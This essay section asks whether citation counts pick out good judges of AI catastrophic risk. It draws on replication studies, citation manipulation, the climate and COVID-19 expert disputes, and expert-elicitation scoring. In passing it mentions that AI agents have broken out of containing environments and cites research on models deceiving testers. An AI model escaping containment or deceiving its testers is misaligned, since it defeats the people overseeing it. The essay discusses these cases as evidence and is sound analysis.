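The wider literature finds a moderate link between citations and research quality. Thelwall (2026), in *Large language models and responsible research evaluation*, reports that citation-based indicators correlate positively with experts' quality ratings in most fields. Quality here includes originality, rigour and significance. Citations mostly reflect significance or visibility, and they capture rigour least. That is a drawback when choosing judges of risk, who need to be careful about evidence more than they need to be visible. Thelwall also points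 out that citations work better for large comparisons, where individual errors average out, than for single researchers. Scores that language models give to papers now match experts' ratings better than citations do in most fields, though he warns against relying on a model's score for any one paper.

A citation adds the same amount to a paper's count whether or not the citing author understood the paper. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) describes a short 1980 letter about opioid use among hospital patients, which later authors cited as evidence that prescribing opioids was safe. The study matched 13 million sentences containing citations with the corresponding claims in the cited papers. Citations were more faithful when the cited work was recent, easy to access and close to the citing authors' own subject, and less faithful when the first author of the citing paper was more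 senior.

### Findings that fail to replicate

If citations tracked reliability, papers whose findings hold up should be cited more. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, tested this with 80 papers from psychology journals, economics journals, *Nature* and *Science*. Three large projects had repeated the papers' experiments. They treated a finding as replicated if the new experiment gave a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. They then compared Google Scholar citations up to the end of 2019 for the papers that replicated and those that didn't.

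The papers that failed to replicate had, on average, 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. Papers in *Nature* and *Science* at the time received around 40 a year. The gap did not shrink after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations to the failed papers mentioned that the finding had not replicated.

Before the new experiments took place, experts in the field had bet on which findings would replicate, and they predicted the results well. The papers they doubted most had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, but they acknowledge that their data cannot show this.

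Press coverage greatly exaggerated the finding. The statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024) points out that the press release claimed failed papers were cited "153 times more", when the study had found a difference of 153 citations. He also agreed with a correspondent, Carol Ting, that one replication is a crude way to sort papers into good and bad, because a true effect can miss the significance threshold by chance. When Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used the size of the effect in the replication instead, larger effects still went with fewer citations, but the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). They also note that pooling all the projects without adjustments slightly reverses the relation between replication results and citations.

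A commenter on the blog suggested that the pattern could come from selection, if teams tend to choose famous, suspicious-looking studies to repeat. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy say they used these three projects because the projects chose papers by objective rules, which answers much of that worry. A cautious reading is that citations didn't help identify the reliable papers and may have favored the unreliable ones. This doesn't carry over directly to machine learning, where a method that doesn't work on other people's computers should lose its users. But nobody can test a warning about AI catastrophe, or a dismissal of one, by running it, so an interesting claim of that kind has much the same advantage as an interesting psychology experiment.

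### Bought and invented citations

People can also raise citation counts dishonestly. For *The Google Scholar Experiment*, Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013) put false papers online. Google Scholar indexed them, and the citations in them raised the totals on researchers' profiles. For *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) invented a scientist, had a language model write 20 papers under that name, created a Google Scholar profile, and bought 50 citations from a company. The citations arrived within weeks.

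They had found the company by following up five suspicious profiles. Scopus, which is more selective than Google Scholar about what it indexes, was missing an average of 96% of the citations these people received in their best year, compared with 43% for similar researchers. One two-page paper mentioned a single reference in its text but listed 29 references to the same suspicious author at the end. This weakness matters because many people rely on Google Scholar. In the survey that Ibrahim and colleagues sent to faculty at ten top universities, most respondents said they considered citations when evaluating candidates, and over 60% of those got them mainly from Google Scholar.

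Clarivate, which publishes an annual list of highly cited researchers, excluded about 300 candidates (4.5%) in 2021 and about 2,000 (23%) in 2024. It tightened its checks over those years, so the rise reflects better detection as well as more cheating. For the 2025 list, it also stopped counting highly cited papers by people it had excluded the year before, according to Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers list*.

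Language models have added a new source of error by inventing references that look real. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found a sharp rise in references to nonexistent publications after researchers began using these models widely. It conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 such references in 2025 alone. The invented references disproportionately credit men and scholars who are already prominent. This is the Matthew effect without anyone choosing whom to credit, since a model is more likely to produce a famous name that appears often in its training data.

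Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues found about 4 invented references per 10,000 biomedical papers in 2023 and 56.9 per 10,000 by early 2026. Topaz told 林姿辰 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he started the project after a chatbot added a false reference to a commentary he was writing. He missed it when he checked the references, and a journal editor caught it. At the time of the audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had not been corrected or retracted.

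Invented references probably do little to the ranking of the very top scientists. All those Yin reports for 2025 add up to fewer citations than Bengio would gain in three months at his November 2026 rate, and databases don't necessarily count references to papers that don't exist. The effect could be larger for people further down the ranking, where a few dozen citations change someone's position.

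### Guidance on judging individuals

Specialists in research measurement have long warned against ranking people by a single number. The Leiden Manifesto, which five of them published in 2015, sets out ten principles for using such measures. The first is that numbers should support the judgment of experts who know the work, not replace it. The seventh is that evaluators should read and assess a researcher's whole body of work, because the h-index rises with age even if the person publishes nothing new, and varies with the field and the database. A 2022 European agreement on research assessment also cautions against inappropriate use of the h-index.

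People often cite the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which scientists drafted in 2012, for the same point, but its central recommendation is to stop using journals' average citations to judge individual papers and scientists. A person could follow that recommendation fully and still rank scientists by their own citation totals, so the Leiden Manifesto is the better authority here.

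Both documents deal with hiring, promotion and funding, which are at least decisions about research. Another Leiden principle, as Thelwall sets it out, is to measure performance against the mission of the person or group. For a panel on catastrophic risk, that would mean looking at how well its members have judged risks. John Ioannidis is a Stanford professor whose team compiles the best-known public database of top-cited scientists. His *August 2026 data-update for "Updated science-wide author databases of standardized citation indicators"* (2026) adjusts for co-authors and shows results without self-citations, yet he complains in it that some websites present the data as absolute proof of excellence.

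### From citation rank to risk judgment

The indirect argument for highly cited judges has two steps, from citations to skill and from skill to accurate judgment. Nobody has measured either of them for AI risk, so the correlations below are assumptions chosen to show how the arithmetic works. Suppose that among AI researchers citation rank correlates 0.4 with technical skill, that technical skill correlates 0.3 with accuracy in forecasting AI risks, and that citations have no other link with accuracy. Measuring everything in standard deviations from the field's average gives

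skill = 0.4 × citations + unrelated influences

accuracy = 0.3 × skill + unrelated influences

Substituting the first line into the second gives accuracy = 0.3 × 0.4 × citations + unrelated influences, so the correlation between citations and accuracy is 0.12. If citations follow a bell curve, which is roughly true of their logarithms, the most cited 1% of researchers average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. Their expected accuracy is then 2.67 × 0.12, or about 0.32, standard deviations above average.

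That is a small advantage. If one researcher were drawn at random from the most-cited 1% and another from the whole field, the first would be the more accurate forecaster about 59% of the time. About 37% of the top group would still be worse forecasters than the average researcher.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that there is no other link. With correlations of 0.4 and 0.3, the third correlation could be anywhere from −0.75 to 0.99. Other links are plausible in both directions. Famous scientists may hear about unreleased systems earlier than others do, which would help them. They may also be too busy to think much about catastrophe, or find it harder to change a position they have taken in public. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions.

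| Citations and skill | Skill and accuracy | Added by other links | Citations and accuracy | Advantage of the top 1% (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.12 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The 0.4 is a reasonable guess. If both rankings followed bell curves, Koltun and Hafner's average of 0.16 for the h-index would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.25, and the 0.32 for h-frac to about 0.48, though awards are only a rough measure of skill. The 0.3 is much less certain, because the chance of a catastrophe also depends on how people and institutions behave.

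The result also depends on the calculation's straight-line form. Skill might help mainly by preventing basic mistakes, such as believing that a chatbot stores its answers in a database. Most of the benefit would then come from basic knowledge of the field, and the 0.32 would be too high.

Citation counts still have some advantages. Anyone can look them up, so a reader can check whether an organiser has picked a panel of unknowns who agree with each other. They are also hard to fake at the very top. Ibrahim and colleagues found that among Nobel laureates and the ten most cited scientists in machine learning, neuroscience and bioinformatics, citations arriving in bulk from the same papers rarely made up more than 10% of a scientist's total and never more than 20%. Fifty purchased citations would not help someone competing with Bengio. Using counts also screens out people with no technical record,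 which is useful in a subject that attracts many confident amateurs.

Citation counts work well for this last purpose, and a modest threshold is enough. On the same assumptions, the top 10% of researchers by citations have an expected advantage of 0.21 standard deviations, two thirds of what the top 1% have. The threshold would need exceptions, because it excludes people such as security engineers who know a lot about how systems fail but publish little.

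A modest threshold also leaves more people to choose from. Suppose an organiser wants 20 judges from a field of 20,000. Taking the 20 most cited gives an expected advantage of about 0.4 standard deviations. If the organiser instead keeps the 2,000 most cited and picks the 20 who do best on a forecasting test, the expected advantage is about 1.0 standard deviations. This again rests on an assumption, that test results are unrelated to citations and correlate 0.3 with accuracy on AI risk.

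## Citation rankings in the climate and COVID-19 disputes

Researchers have used citations to compare the sides in public disputes about risk, first over climate change and then over COVID-19. In both cases, as with AI, governments had to act on expert opinion before anyone knew the outcome. In the climate dispute, the most published and most cited scientists were on the side the physical evidence supports, but in the COVID-19 dispute the two sides' citation counts differed little.

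### Climate researchers ranked by papers and citations

Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010), in *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*, compared scientists who accepted that human emissions had caused much of the warming of the previous half century with scientists who did not. They identified both groups from public documents rather than a survey. The convinced group had signed one of four statements on climate policy or had helped write the scientific volume of the 2007 report by the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The unconvinced group had signed statements or petitions expressing doubt, some as early as 1992. Of the 1,372 researchers, only three appeared in both groups, two of them because they had signed something they did not support.

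Anderegg and colleagues then counted each person's climate papers on Google Scholar and dropped everyone with fewer than 20, which left 908 people. They ranked these people by number of climate papers, as a measure of expertise. Only one of the top 50 was unconvinced, and about 97% of the leading researchers accepted the IPCC's main conclusions. Anderegg and colleagues also compared citations to each person's four most cited papers, as a measure of prominence. These papers averaged 172 citations for the convinced scientists and 105 for the unconvinced.

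The 97% figure comes from ranking researchers by how many climate papers they had published. The study compared citations only as a secondary check, and that comparison included papers on any subject. Anyone who cites the study as a precedent for ranking AI scientists by total citations is therefore relying on its secondary check rather than its main ranking.

Part of the comparison looks circular. The IPCC picks its authors largely for their research, so a group full of IPCC authors will look accomplished whatever its members think. Only 117 of the 619 IPCC contributors had signed one of the four statements, and Anderegg and colleagues assumed that the others agreed with the signers about the science. In defence, they noted that only one of the 619 had signed a sceptical statement, and that the results were similar without the IPCC authors who had signed nothing. That deals with the problem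 fairly well.

A harder objection to answer is that the majority in any field supplies most of its reviewers and citations, and early leads in citations tend to grow. Bodenstein (2010), in *Regarding Anderegg et al. and climate change credibility*, argued that the larger camp would do better on these measures anyway because its members cite one another. The climate scientist Judith Curry (2011), in *Politics of climate expertise. Part II*, criticised the cutoff for the number of climate papers, giving the example of Syun Akasofu, a reputable solar physicist and climate sceptic who was excluded because he had too few. The cutoff removed about 80% of the unconvinced group and under 10% of the convinced one.

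Some critics said that journals suppressed sceptical papers. Anderegg and colleagues replied that Google Scholar also covers journals that welcome such papers, and they pointed to credentials that journal editors do not control. In a sample of the unconvinced, 30% had no documented doctorate or one outside the natural sciences, compared with an estimated 5% of scientists publishing in climate journals. Nearly half of the rest specialised in geology. This evidence makes suppression an unlikely explanation for most of the gap, but it has little bearing on well-qualified dissenters like Akasofu.

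In a letter, a scientist named Aarstad objected that the dominant view among scientists may not be true. Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010) answered in *Reply to Aarstad* that society has to manage the risk now and cannot wait to find out who was right. That is a good reason to rely on experts, but it does not show that citation counts identify the experts who are right.

### Media attention and scientific authority

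Most people learn about scientists from the news rather than from their papers. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, measured how closely media coverage matched scientific authority. They listed 386 contrarians, meaning people who publicly oppose the mainstream view of climate change. The names came from speakers at a think tank's conferences, lead authors of a rival to the IPCC report, and a database kept by DeSmog, a project that documents climate disinformation. They compared how often these contrarians and the 386 scientists whose papers on climate change were cited most appeared in about 100,000 media articles.

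The contrarians included politicians and business people, and only 224 of them had published a paper on climate change. Petersen and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with those 224 and the 224 most cited scientists.

| Media articles featuring each group | Contrarians | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| All 386 in each group, all outlets | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| All 386 in each group, 30 mainstream outlets | 2,482 | 2,463 |
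| 224 in each group, all outlets | 16,670 | 15,896 |
| 224 in each group, 30 mainstream outlets | 1,619 | 2,235 |

The 224 scientists had 7.6 times as many citations as the 224 contrarians, but this means little alone because the researchers had picked the scientists for their citations. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020) acknowledged in *Addendum* that presenting it as a finding would be "tautological". The informative result is that even in mainstream outlets, the scientists got only 38% more coverage despite their large lead in citations. Comparing groups of equal size somewhat exaggerates this mismatch between citations and coverage. There are few prominent contrarians and thousands of climate scientists, so a reporter who wants a mainstream view can easily quote someone outside the 386.

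Reporters who wanted a dissenter on climate usually had to look outside the most cited scientists, but on AI risk, LeCun is both a dissenter and one of the most cited researchers. By the measure Petersen and colleagues used, an article that gives Hinton and LeCun equal space is not false balance.

Both teams ran into trouble for sorting people into camps. Critics called the Anderegg study a blacklist, although it named nobody. In an *Author Correction* (2019), Petersen and colleagues removed individuals' names from their figures. O'Neill and Boykoff objected to labels such as "climate denier". In *Reply to O'Neill and Boykoff* (2010), Anderegg, Prall and Harold conceded that their method could not distinguish between positions within the unconvinced group. A similar count for AI would group someone who thinks AI takeover is impossible with someone who expects it in a century.

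### The Great Barrington Declaration and the John Snow Memorandum

In October 2020 two groups of scientists published opposing strategies for the pandemic. The Great Barrington Declaration called for protecting people at high risk and assumed that the population would inevitably reach herd immunity, the point at which enough people are immune to stop a disease spreading freely. The John Snow Memorandum replied that this protection might not be achievable and that it was unethical to aim for herd immunity through infection. Many commentators described the Declaration as a fringe view.

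In *Citation impact and social media visibility*, Ioannidis (2022) tested that description with his own citation database. He counted a signatory as top-cited if they ranked in the top 2% of their field, or in the top 100,000 of all scientists, on an index that adjusts for co-authorship. He also looked up the signatories' Twitter accounts.

| Key signatories, April 2021 | Great Barrington (47) | John Snow (34) |
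|---|---|---|
| Top-cited over whole career | 20 (43%) | 11 (32%) |
| Top-cited in 2019 alone | 19 (40%) | 14 (41%) |
| Top-cited on either measure | 21 (45%) | 15 (44%) |
| Personal Twitter account | 19 (40%) | 34 (100%) |
| Median Twitter followers | 0 | 31,600 |
| More than 50,000 followers | 3 | 10 |

Chance could easily explain the citation differences. Ioannidis concluded that many leading scientists supported each document and that the John Snow group's Twitter following might have made its view seem dominant.

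Gelman, in *The epidemiologists and the Kardashians* (2022), pointed out that Ioannidis had asked whether the Declaration was a minority view among experts but had measured how eminent its signatories were, which does not answer that question. If 900 of 1,000 top-cited scientists in the relevant fields favoured one strategy and 100 the other, each side would still need only 15 or 20 of them to launch a document, so the two lists of signatories could look equally distinguished. Ioannidis himself noted that the vast majority of the most influential scientists had signed neither document.

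Long lists of signatories have the same weakness. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* discusses a list of more than 1,000 "scientists" who reject evolution, which includes surgeons and civil engineers. The world has at least 10 million scientists by that broad definition, so 1,000 dissenters are compatible with a 99.99% consensus. The same caution applies to open letters about AI, whether they warn of extinction or dismiss the risk. A short list of highly cited names shows that a view has serious supporters, but not how common the view is.

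Ioannidis also used the Kardashian index, which began as a joke. Hall (2014), in *The Kardashian index*, worried that some scientists were famous for being famous, like the television personality Kim Kardashian. He picked a "randomish" set of 40 scientists on Twitter and fitted a curve to their citations and followers:

expected followers = 43.3 × citations^0.32

The index is a scientist's actual number of followers divided by the expected number, and Hall called anyone above 5 a "Science Kardashian". Someone with 10,000 citations should have about 825 followers, so 4,125 followers would give them a score of 5 and 50,000 would give them a score of 61. Having a hundred times as many citations raises the expected number of followers only about fourfold. Hall called the index "just a bit of fun" and advised high scorers to get off Twitter and write papers.

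Among signatories with more than 50,000 followers, Ioannidis found scores from 363 to 2,569. These scores are almost meaningless because, as he acknowledged, Twitter had grown enormously since 2014 and the pandemic had brought many of these scientists new followers. The surgeon David Gorski, who blogs as Orac (2022), complained that Ioannidis and his peer reviewers had apparently not realized the index was a joke. Gelman at first thought Ioannidis was using the index satirically, to mock all measures of eminence, but his readers persuaded him that the article was partly serious. Even if the index is taken seriously, a high score shows only that many people follow a scientist with relatively few citations, which is also true of scientists who are good at explaining their subject.

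Ioannidis (2020) argued in *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era* that the number of signatories should not decide scientific truth, and in the later article he also rejected counting votes weighted by citations. The documents were policy proposals, not scored forecasts, so the episode does not show which signatories had better judgment.

### Why citations pointed the right way on climate

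The climate rankings were based on work about the question in dispute. Anderegg and colleagues counted climate papers, and Petersen and colleagues counted only citations to climate papers, so a distinguished meteorologist got no credit for work on other subjects. In *What do climate scientists think?* (2010), Gavin Schmidt and Eric Steig observed that citation statistics mislead mostly when they are used to compare people in different fields. Some critics wanted to count only specialists in detecting human-caused warming and separating it from natural change. Anderegg and colleagues answered that this narrower criterion would shrink the convinced group substantially and leave almost nobody in the unconvinced group.

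Many of the COVID-19 signatories' citations were for work on other subjects. Only the Great Barrington side had top-cited signatories from fields such as cardiology, nutrition and philosophy, while only the John Snow side had them from virology and respiratory medicine. Some of that range was useful, since lockdowns affect far more than infections, but a top-2% rank in nutrition research is little evidence that someone can predict how a virus will spread.

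The dispute over AI catastrophe is closer to the COVID-19 case, because the three laureates earned most of their citations for neural network methods. Researchers who cite Bengio's paper on generating images or LeCun's early work on image recognition are not endorsing Bengio's view of extinction risk or LeCun's dismissal of it.

Counting only papers about AI catastrophe would introduce a new bias. Scientists who think an AI takeover is implausible have little reason to write about it, so those who do are likely to be worried, whether or not the worry is justified. Climate research has less of this problem because scientists can measure ocean temperatures without first taking a view on what is warming them. The closest equivalent in AI is work on narrower questions, such as whether models deceive their testers or whether safety training holds up in new situations. Sceptics can publish on these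 questions too, and citations to that work would be a better guide than total citations.

Climate research also had decades of predictions that people could check. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that more carbon dioxide would warm the surface and cool the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. A brighter sun would have warmed both. Later measurements found the predicted pattern. When measurements can contradict a theory, its supporters eventually lose citations if it is wrong, so citation counts become some evidence of who is right. Some narrow warnings about AI have passed a test of this kind, including that AI agents would break out of the environments meant to contain them. The inference from those incidents to human extinction has had no comparable test.

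A field's maturity matters as well. In a passage reprinted in Curry's *A peculiar kind of science* (2015), the historian Spencer Weart remarks that he had told the story of research on climate impacts since the 1960s without naming a single individual. He described committees that reviewed dozens of papers, and later hundreds, each adding a little. One scientist's mistake counts for less in such a literature. Nobody could yet write the history of AI risk that way, because so much of the public argument is still about what individuals such as Hinton or LeCun have recently said.

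Agreement among experts is also stronger evidence when they reach it independently. Climate scientists could compare evidence from thermometers, ice cores and satellites. Deep learning researchers learned much of their subject from the same few groups. *No Trespassing!* points out that scientists depend on one another so heavily that outsiders can hardly tell how independent their opinions are. If Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all agreed about catastrophe, their agreement would be weaker evidence than three independent opinions.

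The plainest difference from climate is that the most-cited AI researchers disagree about catastrophic risk. One survey of about 3,000 earth scientists, which Petersen and colleagues cite, found that agreement on human-caused warming was highest among the most expert climatologists. The surveys of AI researchers found no such pattern by citation count. A ranking can help an outsider when the people at the top agree and the dissenters cluster lower down, but neither is true for AI catastrophe.

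## Experts tested on questions with known answers

Neither the surveys of AI researchers nor the climate and COVID-19 comparisons checked whether eminent scientists give more accurate answers. Checking that requires asking them questions with known answers and scoring the results. Organisers often do this in expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from experts where data are lacking. Alongside the questions of interest, the organisers ask seed questions, which come from the experts' field and have answers the organisers know or will soon learn. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives the example of a panel on childhood vaccination that meets in November 2019 and estimates figures from a World Health Organization report due in December.

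Organisers can weight each expert's answer by their score on the seed questions, which is called performance weighting, or give every expert's answer the same weight, which is called equal weighting. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known form of performance weighting, the classical model, in the late 1980s. Public bodies have used the classical model for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

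### Scoring experts with the classical model

Each expert answers a question with three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a seed question from a study at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The experts had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, and the true number was 200. Someone who answers 50, 150 and 600 thinks there is a 90% chance that the number is between 50 and 600.

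The three quantiles divide the possible answers into four ranges. Over many questions, the truth should land in these ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst counts where it did land and calculates

G = 2 × M × Σ s × ln(s / p)

where M is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true answers that landed in a range, p is the share that should have landed there, and the sum runs over the four ranges. G is 0 when the shares match exactly, and it grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a G at least this large by chance. Statisticians call this a p-value, and the analyst looks it up in a standard distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). Unlike with the Brier score, higher is better.

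Suppose three experts, A, B and C, answer ten seed questions each. C is overconfident. The truth lands below her 5% quantile three times, in each of the two middle ranges twice, and above her 95% quantile three times. Her 90% ranges have missed six times out of ten, when they should have missed about once. For her,

G = 2 × 10 × [2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.45)] ≈ 15.0

which gives a calibration score of about 0.002. A perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly about once in 550 tests.

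For A, 0, 5, 5 and 0 true answers fall in the four ranges. Empty ranges add nothing to the sum, so G is 2 × 10 × 2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.45), or about 2.1, and the calibration score is about 0.55. Perhaps A's ranges are a little too wide, but ten questions are too few to tell. For B, the counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1, which give a score of 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions because the expected counts (0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5) are not whole numbers.

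Calibration alone would reward experts for ranges so wide that they are useless, like the forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain every day. The analyst therefore also calculates an information score, which measures how far the expert's probabilities depart from spreading them evenly over all plausible values. Suppose a question asks for a percentage and the expert answers 40, 50 and 60. The four ranges take up 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% of the scale, and the score is

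2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.40) + 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45 / 0.10) ≈ 1.15

The wider answer of 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55.

The analyst then multiplies each expert's two scores, removes anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff, and weights the remaining experts in proportion to the results. In the table, A and C each have an average information score of 1.15, and B has 0.55.

| Expert | True answers in each range | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
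|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 1.15 | 0.63 | 58% |
| B | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 42% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0% |

Any cutoff between 0.002 and 0.55 gives these weights. In practice, the software tries several cutoffs and keeps the one that produces the best-scoring combined judgment. A cutoff also helps keep experts honest, because Cooke's proof that they do best in the long run by stating their real beliefs requires one.

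Calibration affects an expert's weight far more than information does, because calibration scores vary by factors of thousands or millions, while information scores usually vary by a factor of a few. C gets no weight despite being twice as informative as B. A and B are both well calibrated, but A gets more weight because A's ranges are narrower.

The combined judgment is an average of the experts' probabilities, not of their quantiles. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the quantiles gives 5 to 6, which neither expert considers plausible. On the ground beef question, the 48 experts' medians averaged 533, but the median of the combined judgment was close to the true value of 200 with either kind of weighting.

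An expert's calibration score can fall when her estimates become more accurate. Hanea and Nane take an expert with the top score of 0.83 and change four of her middle estimates to match the true answers exactly. Her score falls to 0.39, because a true answer equal to the 50% quantile counts as falling in the range below it. They advise against reading much into differences between scores above about 0.05, and note that the chi-squared distribution is only a rough approximation with ten questions.

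Most experts score below 0.05 on calibration. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts in studies conducted before 2006 fell below this level, and Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi report about three quarters for 530 experts in later studies. The organisers had selected these people for their knowledge of the subject, so being a recognised expert does not guarantee good calibration. Combined judgments did much better. In 74 studies, only 6.7% of them, whether weighted equally or by performance, scored below 0.05.

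### Citation weights on seven nuclear safety panels

Good seed questions take time and money to write, so Cooke hoped to find a cheaper way to weight experts, such as by citations. *On the Performance of Social Network and Likelihood Based Expert Weighting Schemes* (Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang, 2008) is the most direct test of whether citations identify better judges. It used data from a large European Union and US study of what happens after a nuclear power plant accident. In that study, seven panels of four to eight experts had answered seed questions on subjects such as how radioactive material spreads through the air and enters food.

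Each expert's weight depended on how many papers by the other panel members cited that expert. The count excluded self-citations, which in most cases outnumbered the citations from the rest of the panel. This measure is more relevant than a total citation count, because the people citing an expert work on the same subject. But it relies on few citations. The analysis of the two deposition panels, which estimated how radioactive material settles on the ground, used only 37.

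The table gives calibration multiplied by information for each panel's combined judgment under the three kinds of weights. The paper's appendix lists every expert's citation weight and score, so the rank correlation between the two can be added.

| Panel | Experts | Citation weights | Equal weights | Performance weights | Correlation of citations with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early health effects | 7 | 0.0005 | 0.015 | 0.17 | −0.23 |
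| Radiation dose inside the body | 6 | 0.043 | 0.058 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Soil and plants | 4 | 0.00000008 | 0.00000007 | 0.000001 | 0.11 |
| Farm animals | 7 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Wet deposition | 7 | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.10 | −0.48 |
| Dry deposition | 8 | 0.061 | 0.0003 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Spread through the air | 8 | 0.12 | 0.064 | 0.38 | 0.95 |

Performance weights did best on every panel, but Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang scored them on the same seed questions used to set them, which gave them an unfair advantage. The comparison between citation weights and equal weights is fair, since neither uses the seed questions. The researchers report that citation weights beat equal weights on four of the seven panels. By the combined scores, citation weights won on five, but one of those is the soil and plants panel, where all three combinations scored close to zero. Cooke and his colleagues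 attribute those low scores to the panel's small size.

Four or five wins out of seven is close to what coin flips would produce. The two largest wins, on wet and dry deposition, came from essentially the same group of experts, so they are weaker evidence than wins from two separate panels would be. On wet deposition, two of the three experts with the best individual scores had no citations from the rest of the panel. Citation weights still beat equal weights there by a factor of about 40, because a blend of judgments from people who make different mistakes can be much better calibrated than any one person's. The blend had a calibration score of 0.12, compared with 0.013 for the best individual. Good results from citation weights therefore don't show that the most cited experts were the best judges.

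The correlations measure that more directly. They range from −0.48 to 0.95 and average about 0.2, but there were so few experts that the true average could easily be zero. In the panel with the 0.95 correlation, the most cited expert had nearly two thirds of the citation weight and was also the best calibrated.

Citation weighting performed poorly on the early health panel. Experts who ranked higher on citations tended to rank lower on performance, and the combined judgment had a calibration score of 0.002 with citation weights, compared with 0.09 with equal weights. The expert with the best individual score was the only one no other panel member had cited.

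Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang also checked what would have happened if the organisers had left out uncited experts from the start on the four panels that had them. Removing the one uncited expert from the early health panel cut the calibration score from 0.09 to 0.03 with equal weights, and from 0.39 to 0.02 with performance weights. Removing three experts from the panel on spread through the air lowered the equal-weight score from 0.26 to 0.16. Removing uncited experts made no difference on the dry deposition panel. On the wet deposition panel, it raised the equal-weight score from 0.003 to 0.05 but lowered the performance-weight score from 0.26 to 0.17. They conclude that the data do not support using citations to nominate experts, and that doing so on the early health panel might have been "very dangerous".

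All these people had been selected partly for their publications. Citations might distinguish good judges from bad ones much better in a wider group that included novices. The test is still relevant to using citations to choose between famous and less famous AI scientists, because they have all already published a lot too.

### Status and accuracy among life scientists

Besides counting citations, researchers can measure eminence by asking experts whom they respect. Burgman, McBride and colleagues did this in *Expert Status and Performance* (2011) with 123 experts in medicine, epidemiology, veterinary science and ecology. They held six workshops of 13 to 25 people each in Australia and New Zealand in 2010. The participants ranged from novices to researchers with more than 200 publications.

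Each person first described their career briefly, then privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they would do on the test questions. A person's status was the average rating they received from the others. The participants then answered between five and ten factual questions from their field, discussed the answers as a group, and privately answered again. Burgman and colleagues scored each person on the distance between their best guess and the truth, using a logarithmic scale so that one wild answer could not dominate the score. This measures accuracy in the ordinary sense, unlike the classical model's calibration score.

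The participants largely agreed on who the best experts were. Their self-ratings correlated at 0.85 with the ratings others gave them, and the agreement was strong even in workshops where most people had never met. Status correlated with years of experience in all six workshops, at 0.49 to 0.84. Its correlation with publications was less consistent, ranging from −0.12 to 0.59, and was statistically significant in only two workshops.

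| Workshop | People | Questions | Status and error, before discussion | Status and error, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 24 | 10 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 13 | 8 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 20 | 6 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| 6 | 14 | 8 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

A negative correlation means that people with higher status made smaller errors. None of the twelve correlations is statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that status is a poor guide to performance. But four of the six correlations were negative before the discussion and five of six afterwards, so status probably helped a little. Weighted by workshop size, the correlation between status and accuracy averages about 0.18 in both rounds, just short of statistical significance.

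The real correlation between status and skill could be somewhat stronger, because a test of five to ten questions measures skill only crudely. If only 40% of the variation in test scores reflected lasting differences in skill, an observed correlation of 0.18 would correspond to a true one of about 0.28. Even then, someone who relied on status would often choose the wrong person.

Burgman and colleagues extend their conclusion to publication records, but their data support this less well. They report how status relates to publications and to accuracy, but not how publications relate to accuracy. The study directly tests only reputation among colleagues, which is arguably a better sign of ability than a citation count, since colleagues can take more into account.

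The correlations from the nuclear panels and the workshops are each about 0.2, a little higher than the 0.12 from the earlier calculation, which used assumed figures for AI researchers. The uncertainty range for each correlation includes 0.12. Both correlations come from fields where researchers can look up or measure the answers.

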